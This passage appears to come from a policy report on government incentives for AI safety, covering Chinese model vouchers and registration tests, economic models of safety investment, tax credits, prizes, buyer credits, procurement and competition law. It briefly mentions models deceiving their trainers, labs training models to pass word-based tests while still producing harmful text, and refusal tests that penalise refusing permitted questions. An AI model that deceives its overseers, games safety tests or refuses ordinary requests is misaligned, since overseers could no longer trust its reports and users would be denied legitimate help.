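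The voucher pays up to 50 percent of model costs, with a limit of 5 million yuan per applicant each year. Applicants can rent a model through an API, run one in the cloud, install one on their own servers or buy a machine with a model already on it. Hardware and staff costs don't count as model costs.

Applicants submit their contract, invoices and proof that the CAC has registered the model service. Anyone can look up the registration on the CAC's website. If applicants rent the model, they also need a detailed record of their use, stamped by the supplier. Officials check the documents, experts review the project, and the zone publishes the names of successful applicants before it pays them.

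E-Town doesn't let applicants buy from a related company. Otherwise a lab could sell 10 million yuan of tokens to its own subsidiary and collect 5 million from the zone, even though no money had left the group. Applicants also can't resell the service, which stops them from buying tokens at half price and selling them to companies outside the zone.

Suppose a medical software company spent 1.3 million yuan on an AI project: 800,000 on API calls to registered models, 300,000 on servers and 200,000 on engineers. At the maximum rate, it would receive:

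50% × 800,000 = 400,000 yuan

The subsidy covers half of the model bill but only 31 percent of the project's cost. If the company had spent 200,000 yuan of its API budget on an unregistered model, its subsidy would have fallen by 100,000 yuan, to 300,000 yuan. That loss is a strong incentive to use a registered model if the company knows the rule when it chooses.

Some companies may not have known that they needed to use a registered model. The zone's 2025 guide for demonstration projects, 北京经开区's *人工智能“模型券”专项奖励（标杆型示范应用场景方向）办事指南* (2025), required registration details only "if any". The 2026 guide made registration compulsory and applied the rule retroactively to use from August 9, 2025. A company that read the earlier guide in September 2025 and then chose an unregistered model could have lost its subsidy. But careful companies might have expected the change, because Beijing's city government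 already required registration for its own model voucher in 2024.

The city's voucher is less generous to big spenders. According to 北京市经信局's *模型券奖励政策申报说明*, the voucher covers up to 50 percent of the first million yuan spent on a model's API, 25 percent of the next four million and 10 percent of anything above that. A company that spends 8 million yuan gets at most 1.8 million from the city, compared with 4 million from E-Town. The city's sliding scale is probably better value, because companies that spend this much would likely have bought the model anyway.

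### Discounts at the moment of purchase

Under the refund system, a company that paid for a model in August 2025 could not apply for its money until late June 2026. On July 14, 2026, E-Town opened a platform that deducts the subsidy from the price immediately. The zone's announcement, iEtown's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026), lists a subsidy of up to 65 percent, on top of a group-purchase discount. A 1,000-yuan package can cost as little as 350 yuan, according to 北京青年报's *北京经开区上线全国首个模型券即时补贴平台* (2026). JD Cloud, part of the online retailer JD.com, provides commercial and open-source models through a single account, and the zone's database automatically checks the buyer's credit record.

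The platform could influence the choice of model more than the refunds do. With a refund, a company picks from the whole market and finds out later whether its choice qualifies. On the platform, it sees only the listed models, and a model from elsewhere would have to be up to 65 percent cheaper to compete. That gives whoever picks the listed models a lot of influence. E-Town says it will add more "compliant model services", but neither account of the launch defines "compliant" or mentions registration.

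### Shanghai asks for a pledge

In July 2025 Shanghai announced 300 million yuan, about $42 million, in model vouchers. They cover up to half the cost of a contract, with a maximum of 5 million yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). The terms are nearly the same as E-Town's, but Shanghai doesn't seem to require registration.

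Shanghai's application notice, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), does not mention model registration, and neither do the attached forms. Applicants instead sign a pledge to obey copyright, data security and privacy laws, and not to use the model in ways that endanger national security or the public interest. Suppliers must also run their business properly, a requirement vague enough that officials could perhaps use it to reject an unregistered model. The sample forms name models from the Chinese labs MiniMax and SenseTime.

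Comparing the two places could help researchers measure the registration rule's effect. If voucher recipients in Shanghai use unregistered models much more often than those in E-Town, and the gap opened after E-Town tightened its rule, the rule is probably changing which models recipients choose. Both governments already have most of the data, because applicants submit contracts or audits that identify the models they paid for.

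### What registration tests

Providers that apply for registration assess their own service and submit a report under a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available in AGORA). A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers them all.

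| Group of risks | Types | Minimum number of questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright infringement, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Invading privacy, defamation, harming someone's health |
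| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Wrong or useless medical answers |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks the answers by hand, and does the same with software. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Another test measures refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. Any government that subsidized filters could likewise test both whether they block what they should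 and whether they block too much.

Much of the list would look familiar to an American lab, because filters everywhere commonly cover terrorism, hatred, pornography, privacy and defamation. Three of the eight types in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism. Two more, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, could be political depending on who applies them. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the prohibitions in an early draft largely matched China's existing rules for online content.

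None of the 31 types explicitly covers weapons, hacking or loss of control over an AI system. A request for help making a nerve agent might count as terrorism or as a danger to health, but the provider doesn't have to include one in its question bank. Even if it did, the pass marks would give such questions little weight. For example, a bank of 500 forbidden questions might have 20 on each of the three plainly political types and 20 on biological weapons. A model that answered all 60 political questions would fail because it would refuse at most 88 percent of the bank, while one that answered all 20 weapons questions and refused everything else would pass with 96 percent.

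The standard also covers some computer security. Providers must check the model for hidden backdoors, audit their code and monitor for malicious inputs, including the injection attacks used to hijack agents. Assessors check that the provider has a system to monitor for these attacks and keeps records, but the standard doesn't set a minimum share of attacks that the model must resist. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and its R1 model complied with almost every malicious request in CAISI's test.

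CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese labs compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A provider that writes its own questions also has an incentive to write easy ones. Registration is therefore useful evidence that a lab has worked on political and offensive content, but weak evidence about misuse by a determined attacker or how an agent behaves with real tools.

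### Where the condition can change a choice

The standard defines a generative AI service as one offered "to the public", and it mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Companies that run public chatbots in China generally need a registered service already, so the voucher condition changes nothing for them.

The condition matters more for internal work, such as a factory's maintenance reports or a software company's coding assistant. Suppose a factory can license a registered model for 400,000 yuan a year or an unregistered one that works equally well for 250,000. E-Town's voucher cuts the price of the registered model to 200,000 yuan, making it the cheaper choice. The subsidy then extends a rule for public services to an internal tool.

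Companies that download an open-weight model for free are harder to influence with a voucher for registered models, because they have no model bill to refund. They may also get a different subsidy for running an unregistered model. E-Town's computing voucher refunds up to 30 percent of the cost of renting AI chips, to a limit of 20 million yuan a year, and the conditions in 北京经开区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) do not include registration. This voucher can be worth four times as much as the one that rewards registration.

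Companies can also pay a supplier to install a registered model on their own servers, but some of its safeguards may not come with it. The 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, so that part of the result should also hold for an unmodified copy. Checking users' messages for keywords and suspending repeat offenders depend on the registered service's own software and staff. If the customer retrains the model on its own data, the model may no longer behave as it did in the original test.

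The larger effect may be on labs. A lab that sells only to businesses might not otherwise register, but its customers now lose a subsidy worth up to half of their bill if it doesn't. Some governments also pay labs directly. Since October 2026, Jiangsu province has offered owners of registered services 30 percent of their research and development spending, up to 1 million yuan, according to Xinhua Daily's *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (2026). Applicants compete by score for a limited pool of money. Beijing offers up to 10 percent of computing costs, capped at 300,000 yuan, for models registered since the start of 2026, according to 北京市经信局's *算力券政策申报说明*. For a small lab, that could cover some of the cost of registering.

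Buyers have many registered models to choose from. Beijing had more than 200 in January 2026, or 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), which implies about 670 across China. Foreign ownership does not rule out registration, since Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary registered an in-car voice model in April. Most applicants can probably meet the condition easily, so it probably changes few of their choices.

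### What the governments hope for, and the evidence so far

The governments present the vouchers as a way to spread AI and help local industry, not as a safety measure. Shanghai's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) aims to reduce the cost of innovating and starting a company. E-Town argues that cheaper models let founders concentrate on their products and make one-person companies possible. It designed its platform to remove three obstacles: scattered suppliers, slow refunds and complicated applications.

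The argument about slow refunds is persuasive, because a small company with little cash may not be able to pay a full bill and wait ten months to get half of it back. A discount at purchase solves that problem but removes the expert review that might have caught a useless project.

It is much less clear whether the vouchers work. A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no evaluation of their take-up or effects, though the cities may have unpublished ones. The best available figures come from a related program in Wuxi, Jiangsu, that buys access to more than 20 models in bulk and resells it to local companies. This "Token Supermarket" served more than 50 businesses in roughly its first three months, according to People's Daily Online's *Wuxi's "Token Supermarket"* (2026). One of them, the security technology company Sevice, said its research and development costs had fallen by nearly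 30 percent. That is a single customer's estimate in a state newspaper, and the savings came from bulk buying and convenience, not a voucher.

Zhang and colleagues' elasticity of −0.87, estimated from OpenRouter data, suggests that halving the price would raise use to roughly 1.8 times its previous level. By the earlier formula, each additional yuan of model use at list price would then cost the government about 1.1 yuan. If nine tenths of the additional use would have gone to registered models anyway, moving one yuan's worth of use from an unregistered model would cost 11 yuan. The nine-tenths figure is invented, and Chinese companies may respond differently, but the example shows how expensive a safety condition can be when almost everyone already meets it.

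The limits also allow a few large applicants to use up the budget. Twenty organizations receiving 5 million yuan each would exhaust E-Town's 100 million, and the zone has more than 800 core AI companies. An August 2026 policy reported in 东方财富网's *北京亦庄发布全市首个词元经济政策 每年发放1亿元模型、词元券* (2026) again offers 100 million yuan a year, this time for model and token vouchers together. E-Town publishes the names of successful applicants, so an outside researcher could at least count them and see how many were small.

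### Who decides what is safe

E-Town solved the problem of measuring safety by using the CAC's list of registered models. Officials only have to check whether a model service is on the list, which takes little work and is hard for an applicant to fake. However, E-Town also adopted the CAC's priorities and has no say when they change. If the CAC told labs to suppress discussion of a new topic, E-Town's subsidy would start to favor models that complied, even for uses such as a hospital's internal notes or a company's private research.

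In Jiangsu, the Communist Party's provincial cyberspace office, which has responsibility for online content, helped issue the voucher policy. It therefore has a role in paying the labs that pass its rules. A lab that wanted the money would have a reason to censor more than the law required, even without an order to do so, since a cautious model is less likely to have trouble with registration.

Safety rules can also serve industrial policy. Beijing's computing voucher excludes equipment that national authorities have called a security hazard or merely advised against using. The authorities could use that rule against a chip with a real flaw or a foreign chip that competes with a Chinese one, and the applicant would lose the subsidy either way. Other programs are more openly industrial policy. Beijing's new computing innovation voucher, worth up to 500,000 yuan a year, encourages suppliers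 to use Chinese chips and software, according to 北京青年报's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026). Shanghai pays up to 10 percent of the cost of building "self-reliant" computing facilities, and Wuxi's online store has a separate section for locally produced tokens.

Democracies could misuse a safety subsidy too. The American House committees' proposals, for example, would treat models differently by country of origin, regardless of their safeguards. A government that wanted to pay only for safety could write its own narrow test that covers misuse and hijacking but not political opinions. It could have independent laboratories run the test, and publish the criteria and the results for each type of risk. Outsiders could then see whether a model lost its subsidy for helping with a cyberattack or for criticizing the government.

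## Proposals for tax credits, public computing and government purchasing

Researchers and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe have proposed several ways for governments to pay for AI safety. The proposals differ most in who gets the money.

| Proposal | Who benefits | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | Labs | Spend more on safety research than the year before and publish the results |
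| Milestone prize | The first lab to reach a set level of safety | Pass a test |
| Usage credit | Developers and other buyers | Buy a certified AI service |
| Purchasing priority | Companies that sell to the government | Show leadership in safety |
| Public computing | Mostly researchers and small companies | Propose a suitable project |

A recent economic model helps explain why it matters whether the money goes to labs or to developers.

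### Why a lab can profit from its customers' safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one lab sells access to its AI model to several competing developers, such as travel agencies that use the model in customer-service chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the lab loses nothing directly.

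The lab first decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each developer over an access fee. Each developer decides how much safety work to add, and the developers compete for customers. Their profits are:

lab's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − lab's safety spending

developer's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − developer's safety spending

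Safety work here means collecting examples and training the model on them. Accidents become rarer as the examples accumulate, so a developer's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost per unit = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

The values in this table are invented for a small example. It counts training examples in batches that cost $1,000 each.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | The lab's safety data, counting the model's existing safety as one batch | The lab chooses |
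| k | Safety data that each developer adds | Each developer chooses |
| a | Cost per unit with a perfectly trained model | Not needed here |
| b | Extra cost per unit from accidents if nobody adds safety data | A × b = $100,000 |
| A | How much profit a developer loses as its cost per unit rises | See b |
| β | How quickly accidents fall as data grows | 1 |
| ρ | How well the lab's data suits the developers' work, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
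| λ, λₚ | Price of a batch for a developer and for the lab | $1,000 each |
| m | Number of developers | 8 |
| φ | The lab's share of the gain from each deal | 0.5 |

A travel agency's own data fits its work better than the lab's data does. When ρ is 0.5, four batches of the lab's data are worth only as much as two of the agency's own, because 4 raised to the power 0.5 is 2.

Each developer adds data until another batch would cost more than it saves. Its total, including what the lab's data is worth to it, is then:

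k + n^ρ = (β × A × b ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β)) = (100,000 ÷ 1,000)^(1/2) = 10

At that level, accidents cost each developer $10,000 in profit instead of $100,000. The lab can charge for its part in this, because any safety data it supplies is data the developers don't have to buy. If it charges a flat fee on top of the cost of running the model, and the developers still do some safety work themselves, the lab's most profitable choice is:

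n = (m × φ × ρ × λ ÷ λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)) = (8 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 4

The model already had one of those four batches of safety, so the lab buys the other three for $3,000. This saves each of the eight developers one batch, or $8,000 in total. The lab collects half of that saving, $4,000, through higher fees, so it makes a profit of $1,000 even though it never pays for an accident.

However, the lab buys too few batches. If it bought 15 batches for $15,000, the developers would save $24,000, and the industry would be better off. But the lab would get only half of those savings, $12,000, so it would lose money. Making the lab bear some of the developers' existing accident costs wouldn't help, because the lab would raise its fees to match.

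Charging per token instead of a flat fee raises a developer's cost for each sale, so the developer produces less and has less profit to share. If the eight developers sell moderately similar products, the lab would buy 1.7 batches with per-token fees and three with a flat fee.

Competition between developers raises safety spending. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes from its rivals' losses, each of the eight agencies would stop at about 5.5 batches instead of 10 if they maximized their combined profit. Adding agencies at first reduces safety, since each has less profit to protect and invests less. With enough agencies, the trend reverses, because the lab can spread the cost of its own safety work over so many customers that it does all of it itself.

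Tsoy also calculates the level that is best for companies and consumers together, excluding the direct harm accidents do to consumers. In this example it is about 9.9 batches, almost what the market already provides. A government would therefore need another reason to pay for more, such as uncompensated injuries to customers or bystanders.

### What a subsidy adds and costs

Suppose the government pays half of the cost of safety data, either for the lab or for the developers.

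| Who gets the subsidy | Batches the lab buys | Batches each developer buys | Total behind each product | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 8 | 10 | $0 |
| The lab | 15 | 6 | 10 | $7,500 |
| The developers | 0 | 13.1 | 14.1 | $52,600 |

When the lab gets the subsidy, it does five times as much safety work, but the products become no safer, because the developers do less of their own. With these numbers, a subsidy would have to cover more than 80 percent of the lab's costs to make any product safer.

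Subsidizing the developers reduces accidents by 29 percent. It is expensive, though, because the government pays half the cost of 105 batches, 64 of which the developers would have bought anyway. The lab also stops buying extra data, since its customers can now get their own at half price.

The result reverses if developers do no safety work of their own, which is probably common among small companies that rent a model, and a subsidy to the lab makes every product safer. A government would need to know who does the safety work now before choosing whom to subsidize.

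Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become rarer with more training, not catastrophes. It also has only one lab, so developers can't choose a safer supplier. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several labs and argues that competition would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, provided that switching labs is costly. That may not hold for developers on OpenRouter, who can switch easily.

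Results like these also depend on their assumptions. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model one lab and one developer and find that a weak safety requirement can make the final product less safe than no requirement. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining.

### Tax credits for safety research

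In early 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a 25 percent tax credit for labs' safety research. Axios (2025) reported that the group hoped to add the credit to that year's budget reconciliation bill, a type of bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. It also reported that lawmakers would probably accept a financial incentive more readily than a new rule. The reconciliation bill became law that July without the credit.

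Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax incentive for labs that spend more on safety research than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public plan for managing the risks of their models. Eight kinds of research would count, including protection against attacks, alignment with human values, privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the program, which would expire after ten years.

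The size of the incentive is unclear. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's explanation of the plan, Haykel gives the example of a lab with $40 million of qualifying research. The lab could treat 25 percent of that amount, or $10 million, as tax-exempt income. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the exemption would save the lab $2.1 million, about 5 percent of its research spending. An ordinary 25 percent credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

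Haykel says that requiring labs to spend more than they did the previous year would stop the credit from paying for existing research. That depends on whether the credit covers all of a lab's safety spending or only the increase. Suppose a lab spent $39 million last year and $40 million this year. A credit on all $40 million would cost $10 million for $1 million of extra research, while a credit on the increase would cost $250,000. The existing federal research credit counts only spending above a base amount, according to Tax Notes Federal (2026).

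Even a credit on the increase in safety spending might not lead to any additional spending. A lab that planned to spend $40 million every year could instead alternate between $30 million and $50 million and collect $5 million every second year. Growth is probably a bigger problem. AI labs are expanding so quickly that many would spend more on safety next year anyway, so last year's spending is a poor guide to what they would have spent without the credit.

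Labs could also relabel ordinary research as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Compute Law Blog notes that building a custom AI model often qualifies for the ordinary research credit, which has rates of 20 and 14 percent. A lab that called the same project safety research could earn a further 25 percent.

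Tax inspectors have some means of checking research claims, since companies with large claims must now itemize them in detail, as Thomson Reuters explains. ARI's publication rule would let outside researchers judge the work. An itemized claim can show that a lab paid ten engineers to work on a project, but not whether the project made any model safer.

### Penalties, and the comparison with rare diseases

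University of Alabama law professors Eyal and Arbel propose a broader package in *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*. It would combine a research credit, credits for buyers of safe AI, and rising tax penalties for labs that break safety standards. The penalties would fund public safety research.

The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that these companies had plenty of money and that the credit changed how they spent it. He sees the same problem of priorities at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 or 2 percent.

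The comparison with drugs is weakest on measurement, because a regulator decides whether a new drug works before a company can sell it, and safety research has no equivalent test. In a review of the proposal, Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them later. They think waiting for perfect measures would only favor research into more capable models.

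Arbel considers relabeling unlikely. He argues that labs already have every reason to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the damage to their reputations. But a lab can relabel by doing the research it had already planned and describing it differently on a tax form, which takes no elaborate scheme and diverts no money.

The published version of *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes penalties that would depend more on results, including taking tax benefits back from unsafe labs. On its own, this would be a weak deterrent. A lab that had received $10 million in benefits and saw a 5 percent chance of a serious failure would expect to lose $500,000. It would also have a reason to hide failures. Larger surcharges would deter labs more, but somebody would have to decide which failures the lab could have prevented.

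Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious about what taxes can correct. They note that utilities already measure electricity and water use, so a government could easily tax data centers on either. They doubt that taxes are a good way to address harms such as discrimination or lost privacy. They also suggest using the revenue to pay for audits and expert regulators, which any credit based on safety would need.

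*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, probably far more than any of these credits would cost. But the estimate depends on how much the spending reduces risk, which a credit based on spending does not measure.

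### Prizes for reaching a safety milestone

A government could pay developers only when they meet a safety goal, rather than paying for effort. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a proposal from the German research institute ZEW, would have the EU announce a series of safety milestones, each with a fixed reward. One might require a model to reach a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for facts. The first team to reach a milestone would receive the reward, and the others could compete for the next one.

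Teams would also have to meet a standard for usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Independent testers would try to make each model behave unsafely. A public contest like Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, could measure a model's general quality.

The researchers know that labs may optimize for the test. For example, if a test looked for forbidden words, a lab could train a model that avoids those words but still produces harmful text. They expect a varied group of testers to be harder to fool than a fixed list of questions. That seems right, though varied testers also make the result less predictable for a lab deciding whether to invest.

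Setting the reward is difficult because labs have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Under the ZEW plan, a random sample of registered teams would state the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for an advanced AI chip. Each team would then have to buy chips at the price named by another team that had asked for a similar reward. Teams with more expensive plans probably value chips more, so a team that exaggerated its costs would be charged a price set by one of those teams and would overpay.

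The penalty may be too small to stop labs from exaggerating. Suppose a lab would compete for €20 million but asks for €50 million, and therefore overpays by €10,000 per chip. If it has to buy ten chips, the lie costs €100,000, far less than the millions it could add to the reward. The organizers could require a larger purchase, but that would deter universities and small companies. The researchers also acknowledge that teams could collude to push rewards up.

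A prize can still pay for work already planned, because a lab that was about to reach the milestone would collect the full amount. Paying only the first team also rewards speed and leaves nothing for a lab that reaches the milestone a month later with a safer model. The EU could require winners to release their models openly so that others could copy the safety techniques. But anyone could then remove the safeguards, so publishing the techniques without the trained model might be better.

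### Credits for people who buy safer AI

Eyal and Arbel's credit for buyers is the closest of these proposals to a safety discount. Arbel gives the example of a 10 percent tax credit per token for businesses that use a certified AI service. Certification would cover resistance to attacks, safeguards against misuse, how well people can understand the model's reasoning, and whether the model might deceive the people who train it.

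Applying the elasticity of −0.87 that Zhang and colleagues estimated, a 10 percent discount would raise use of certified services by about 9.6 percent:

cost per additional token = 0.10 × 1.096 ÷ 0.096 = 1.14 times list price

If 37.5 percent of the additional tokens came from less safe models, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-5.6 Terra, each token moved from those models would cost taxpayers about three times its list price. Most of the money would go to companies that already used a certified service.

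A percentage credit also pays more to companies that choose expensive models. The customer-support company in the earlier examples would get $592 a month for using GPT-6.2 Astra and $148 for using Sol, if both had certificates. If only Astra had one, the company would still save $3,848 a month by choosing Sol. Like the Chinese vouchers, the credit would not help a company that runs a free open-weight model on its own computers, because it would have no token bill to claim for. Startups that make a loss would get nothing immediately unless the government paid the credit in cash, which Haykel mentions as an option for loss-making labs.

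Arbel bases the idea on American tax breaks for energy-efficient products, which he says led manufacturers in Korea, Japan and China to redesign their goods. A buyer credit could likewise influence foreign labs that American law can't reach. Unlike a ban based on a model's origin, it would give Alibaba a reason to make Qwen safer.

Energy efficiency is much easier to certify than AI safety, though. A refrigerator's electricity use is a single number that stays roughly the same for years. Narotzki mentions standards from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a possible basis for an AI certificate, but there is no reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims. Arbel would update the requirements once or twice a year. Developers often replace leading models within months, so a slow certifier could approve a model just as users were leaving it.

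Narrower goals might be easier to certify. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) suggests tax incentives to reduce problems such as false answers and copyright infringement. An inspector could use a few hundred questions to test whether a legal research tool invents court cases, and lawyers who chose a tool that passed would receive the credit.

Arbel's opening example may support making safeguards standard instead of discounting them for buyers who ask for them. In 1956, Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no advantage over its rivals. Three years later, Volvo succeeded by including a better belt in every car, and it let other manufacturers copy the design.

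### Government purchasing

Governments also buy AI, so they could favor safer products without creating a new subsidy. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that show leadership in safety. Members would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research.

A large government contract can change a product in ways that a 10 percent credit can't. If an agency requires a log of every action an AI agent takes, the seller has to build that feature and, with the work already done, may offer it to other customers. TransIP did something similar when it set up a system for securing domain names to earn a Dutch discount, then used it on .com names too. The government can also test the product before it pays.

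But officials need standards to test against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the Defense Department has no standardized, comprehensive safety tests for AI. A 2026 executive order created a similar problem by letting the government select "trusted partners" without published criteria, according to the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Without published criteria, companies can't know what to improve, and officials can favor whomever they like. One proposal would have NIST publish criteria and independent federal research centers assess the tests.

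Government buyers may also want fewer safeguards. In 2026, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for public computing in California, writes that the change took one afternoon, although the military had six months to phase out Anthropic's models. Arbel cites the dispute as evidence of how much federal purchasing matters to labs, but it is equally good evidence that purchasing power can work against a lab's safety rules.

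An April 2026 draft bill from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) includes two smaller incentives: a tax credit for teaching employees about cybersecurity and an incentive for government contractors that provide such training. Officials can verify training easily, but a contractor could train all its staff and still choose an unsafe model.

Arbel also recommends public honors, such as a presidential medal for safety research. He points to a federal workplace safety program whose members have about half as many injuries as their industries on average. But companies have to meet the program's standards to join, so many members may have been safer to begin with. He also argues that labs can't reliably fake their way to the top of a public ranking. But current safety tests disagree with each other, which suggests that a lab could choose a ranking that suited its model instead of cheating.

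### Safety conditions on public computing

Some governments offer researchers and small companies free or cheap computing, and could attach safety conditions to it. California's planned cluster, CalCompute, comes closest to this in its stated aims. California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the state's 2025 AI safety law, says the cluster should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". But the text of the section, published by Counsel Stack, names only two things the plan must do to achieve this, and neither mentions safety: support research that benefits the public and give more people access to computing.

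CalCompute does not exist yet. A 14-member group has to plan it and report by January 1, 2027, but the UC CalCompute Coalition says the group can't form until the legislature provides money. State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed no report in August 2026. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research*, the group's report must recommend how to choose which users and projects to support. Those recommendations could include a safety condition.

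The National AI Research Resource, a federal program that began as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers access to computing, data and AI models. It made safe and trustworthy AI one of its first research priorities. That helped researchers who study safety, but it did not set conditions on the models that other projects used. A hospital researcher could receive computing time for a medical project without having to consider how well a model resists misuse.

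The EU's AI Factories give startups and researchers access to supercomputers, data and expert help. Rehse and colleagues concluded in 2024 that none of the EU's AI support programs, including the AI Factories, focused on safety. One program, the Large AI Grand Challenge, funded no startup that said it aimed to make fundamental progress on safety. European AI rules still apply to what these companies sell, but the computing time gives them no further reason to choose a safer model.

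The operator of a public cluster could put a filter and misuse monitoring in front of every model it hosts and let researchers apply for exceptions, which would be simpler than rewarding safe choices. Researchers who download a model and alter it on the cluster could get around the filter, so the operator would also need rules about which experiments to allow.

### Subsidized computing for competing labs

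Computing subsidies carry a different risk when they go to labs that are racing to build the most powerful AI. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) built a model in which any lab can cause a disaster and each lab divides its computing between performance and safety. In the model, cheaper computing lets a lab put more into both. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how much harder systems are to control as they become more powerful.

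Suppose a lab has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and doubles its computing for both purposes. If safety improves with the square root of computing, the extra safety work multiplies the odds by 1.41. Performance also rises by a factor of 1.41. If the odds fall with the square of performance, they halve. The combined effect is:

9 × 1.41 ÷ 2 = 6.4

The chance of a disaster rises from 10 to about 14 percent, even though the lab doubles its safety work. If safety were only slightly harder to achieve at higher performance, the same subsidy would reduce the risk.

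Giving cheap computing only to the most careful lab can also backfire. Its rivals may cut corners to keep up, and the favored lab's safety gains may not make up for that. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a lab that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy can work, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favored lab no longer has to hurry, but it would require a government to choose a winner and trust it.

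*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the effect of extra resources on safety depends on how many labs are competing. In its model, giving every lab more resources always speeds up the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. With few labs, the extra resources can also make that arrival safer, because each lab can do more safety work. Beyond a certain number of labs, they make it less safe. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reports that the researchers also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed, since it could encourage private labs to be more cautious.

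None of these researchers estimated their models from data on real labs. A government that wanted to use the results would need to know how many labs are seriously competing and how much harder safety becomes as AI improves. It can roughly count the labs, but nobody has a good estimate of how quickly safety gets harder.

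## When competition law limits a safety discount

A lab or cloud company could start a safety discount without waiting for a tax credit or a public computing program. Competition law leaves a company fairly free to set its own prices, less free if it dominates its market, and hardly free if it sets prices together with rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 covers both agreements between companies and attempts by one company to gain or keep a monopoly. Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union make much the same distinction. No court seems to have ruled on a safety discount for AI, so lawyers would have to argue from older cases about cigarettes, nail guns and washing machines.

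### One lab discounts its own filtered model

If OpenAI took 10 percent off GPT-6.2 Sol for developers who kept a filter on, a rival lab might complain that the price was predatory, meaning low enough to drive competitors out. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, the rival would have to prove both that the price was below a suitable measure of OpenAI's costs and that OpenAI was likely to recover its losses later by charging more.

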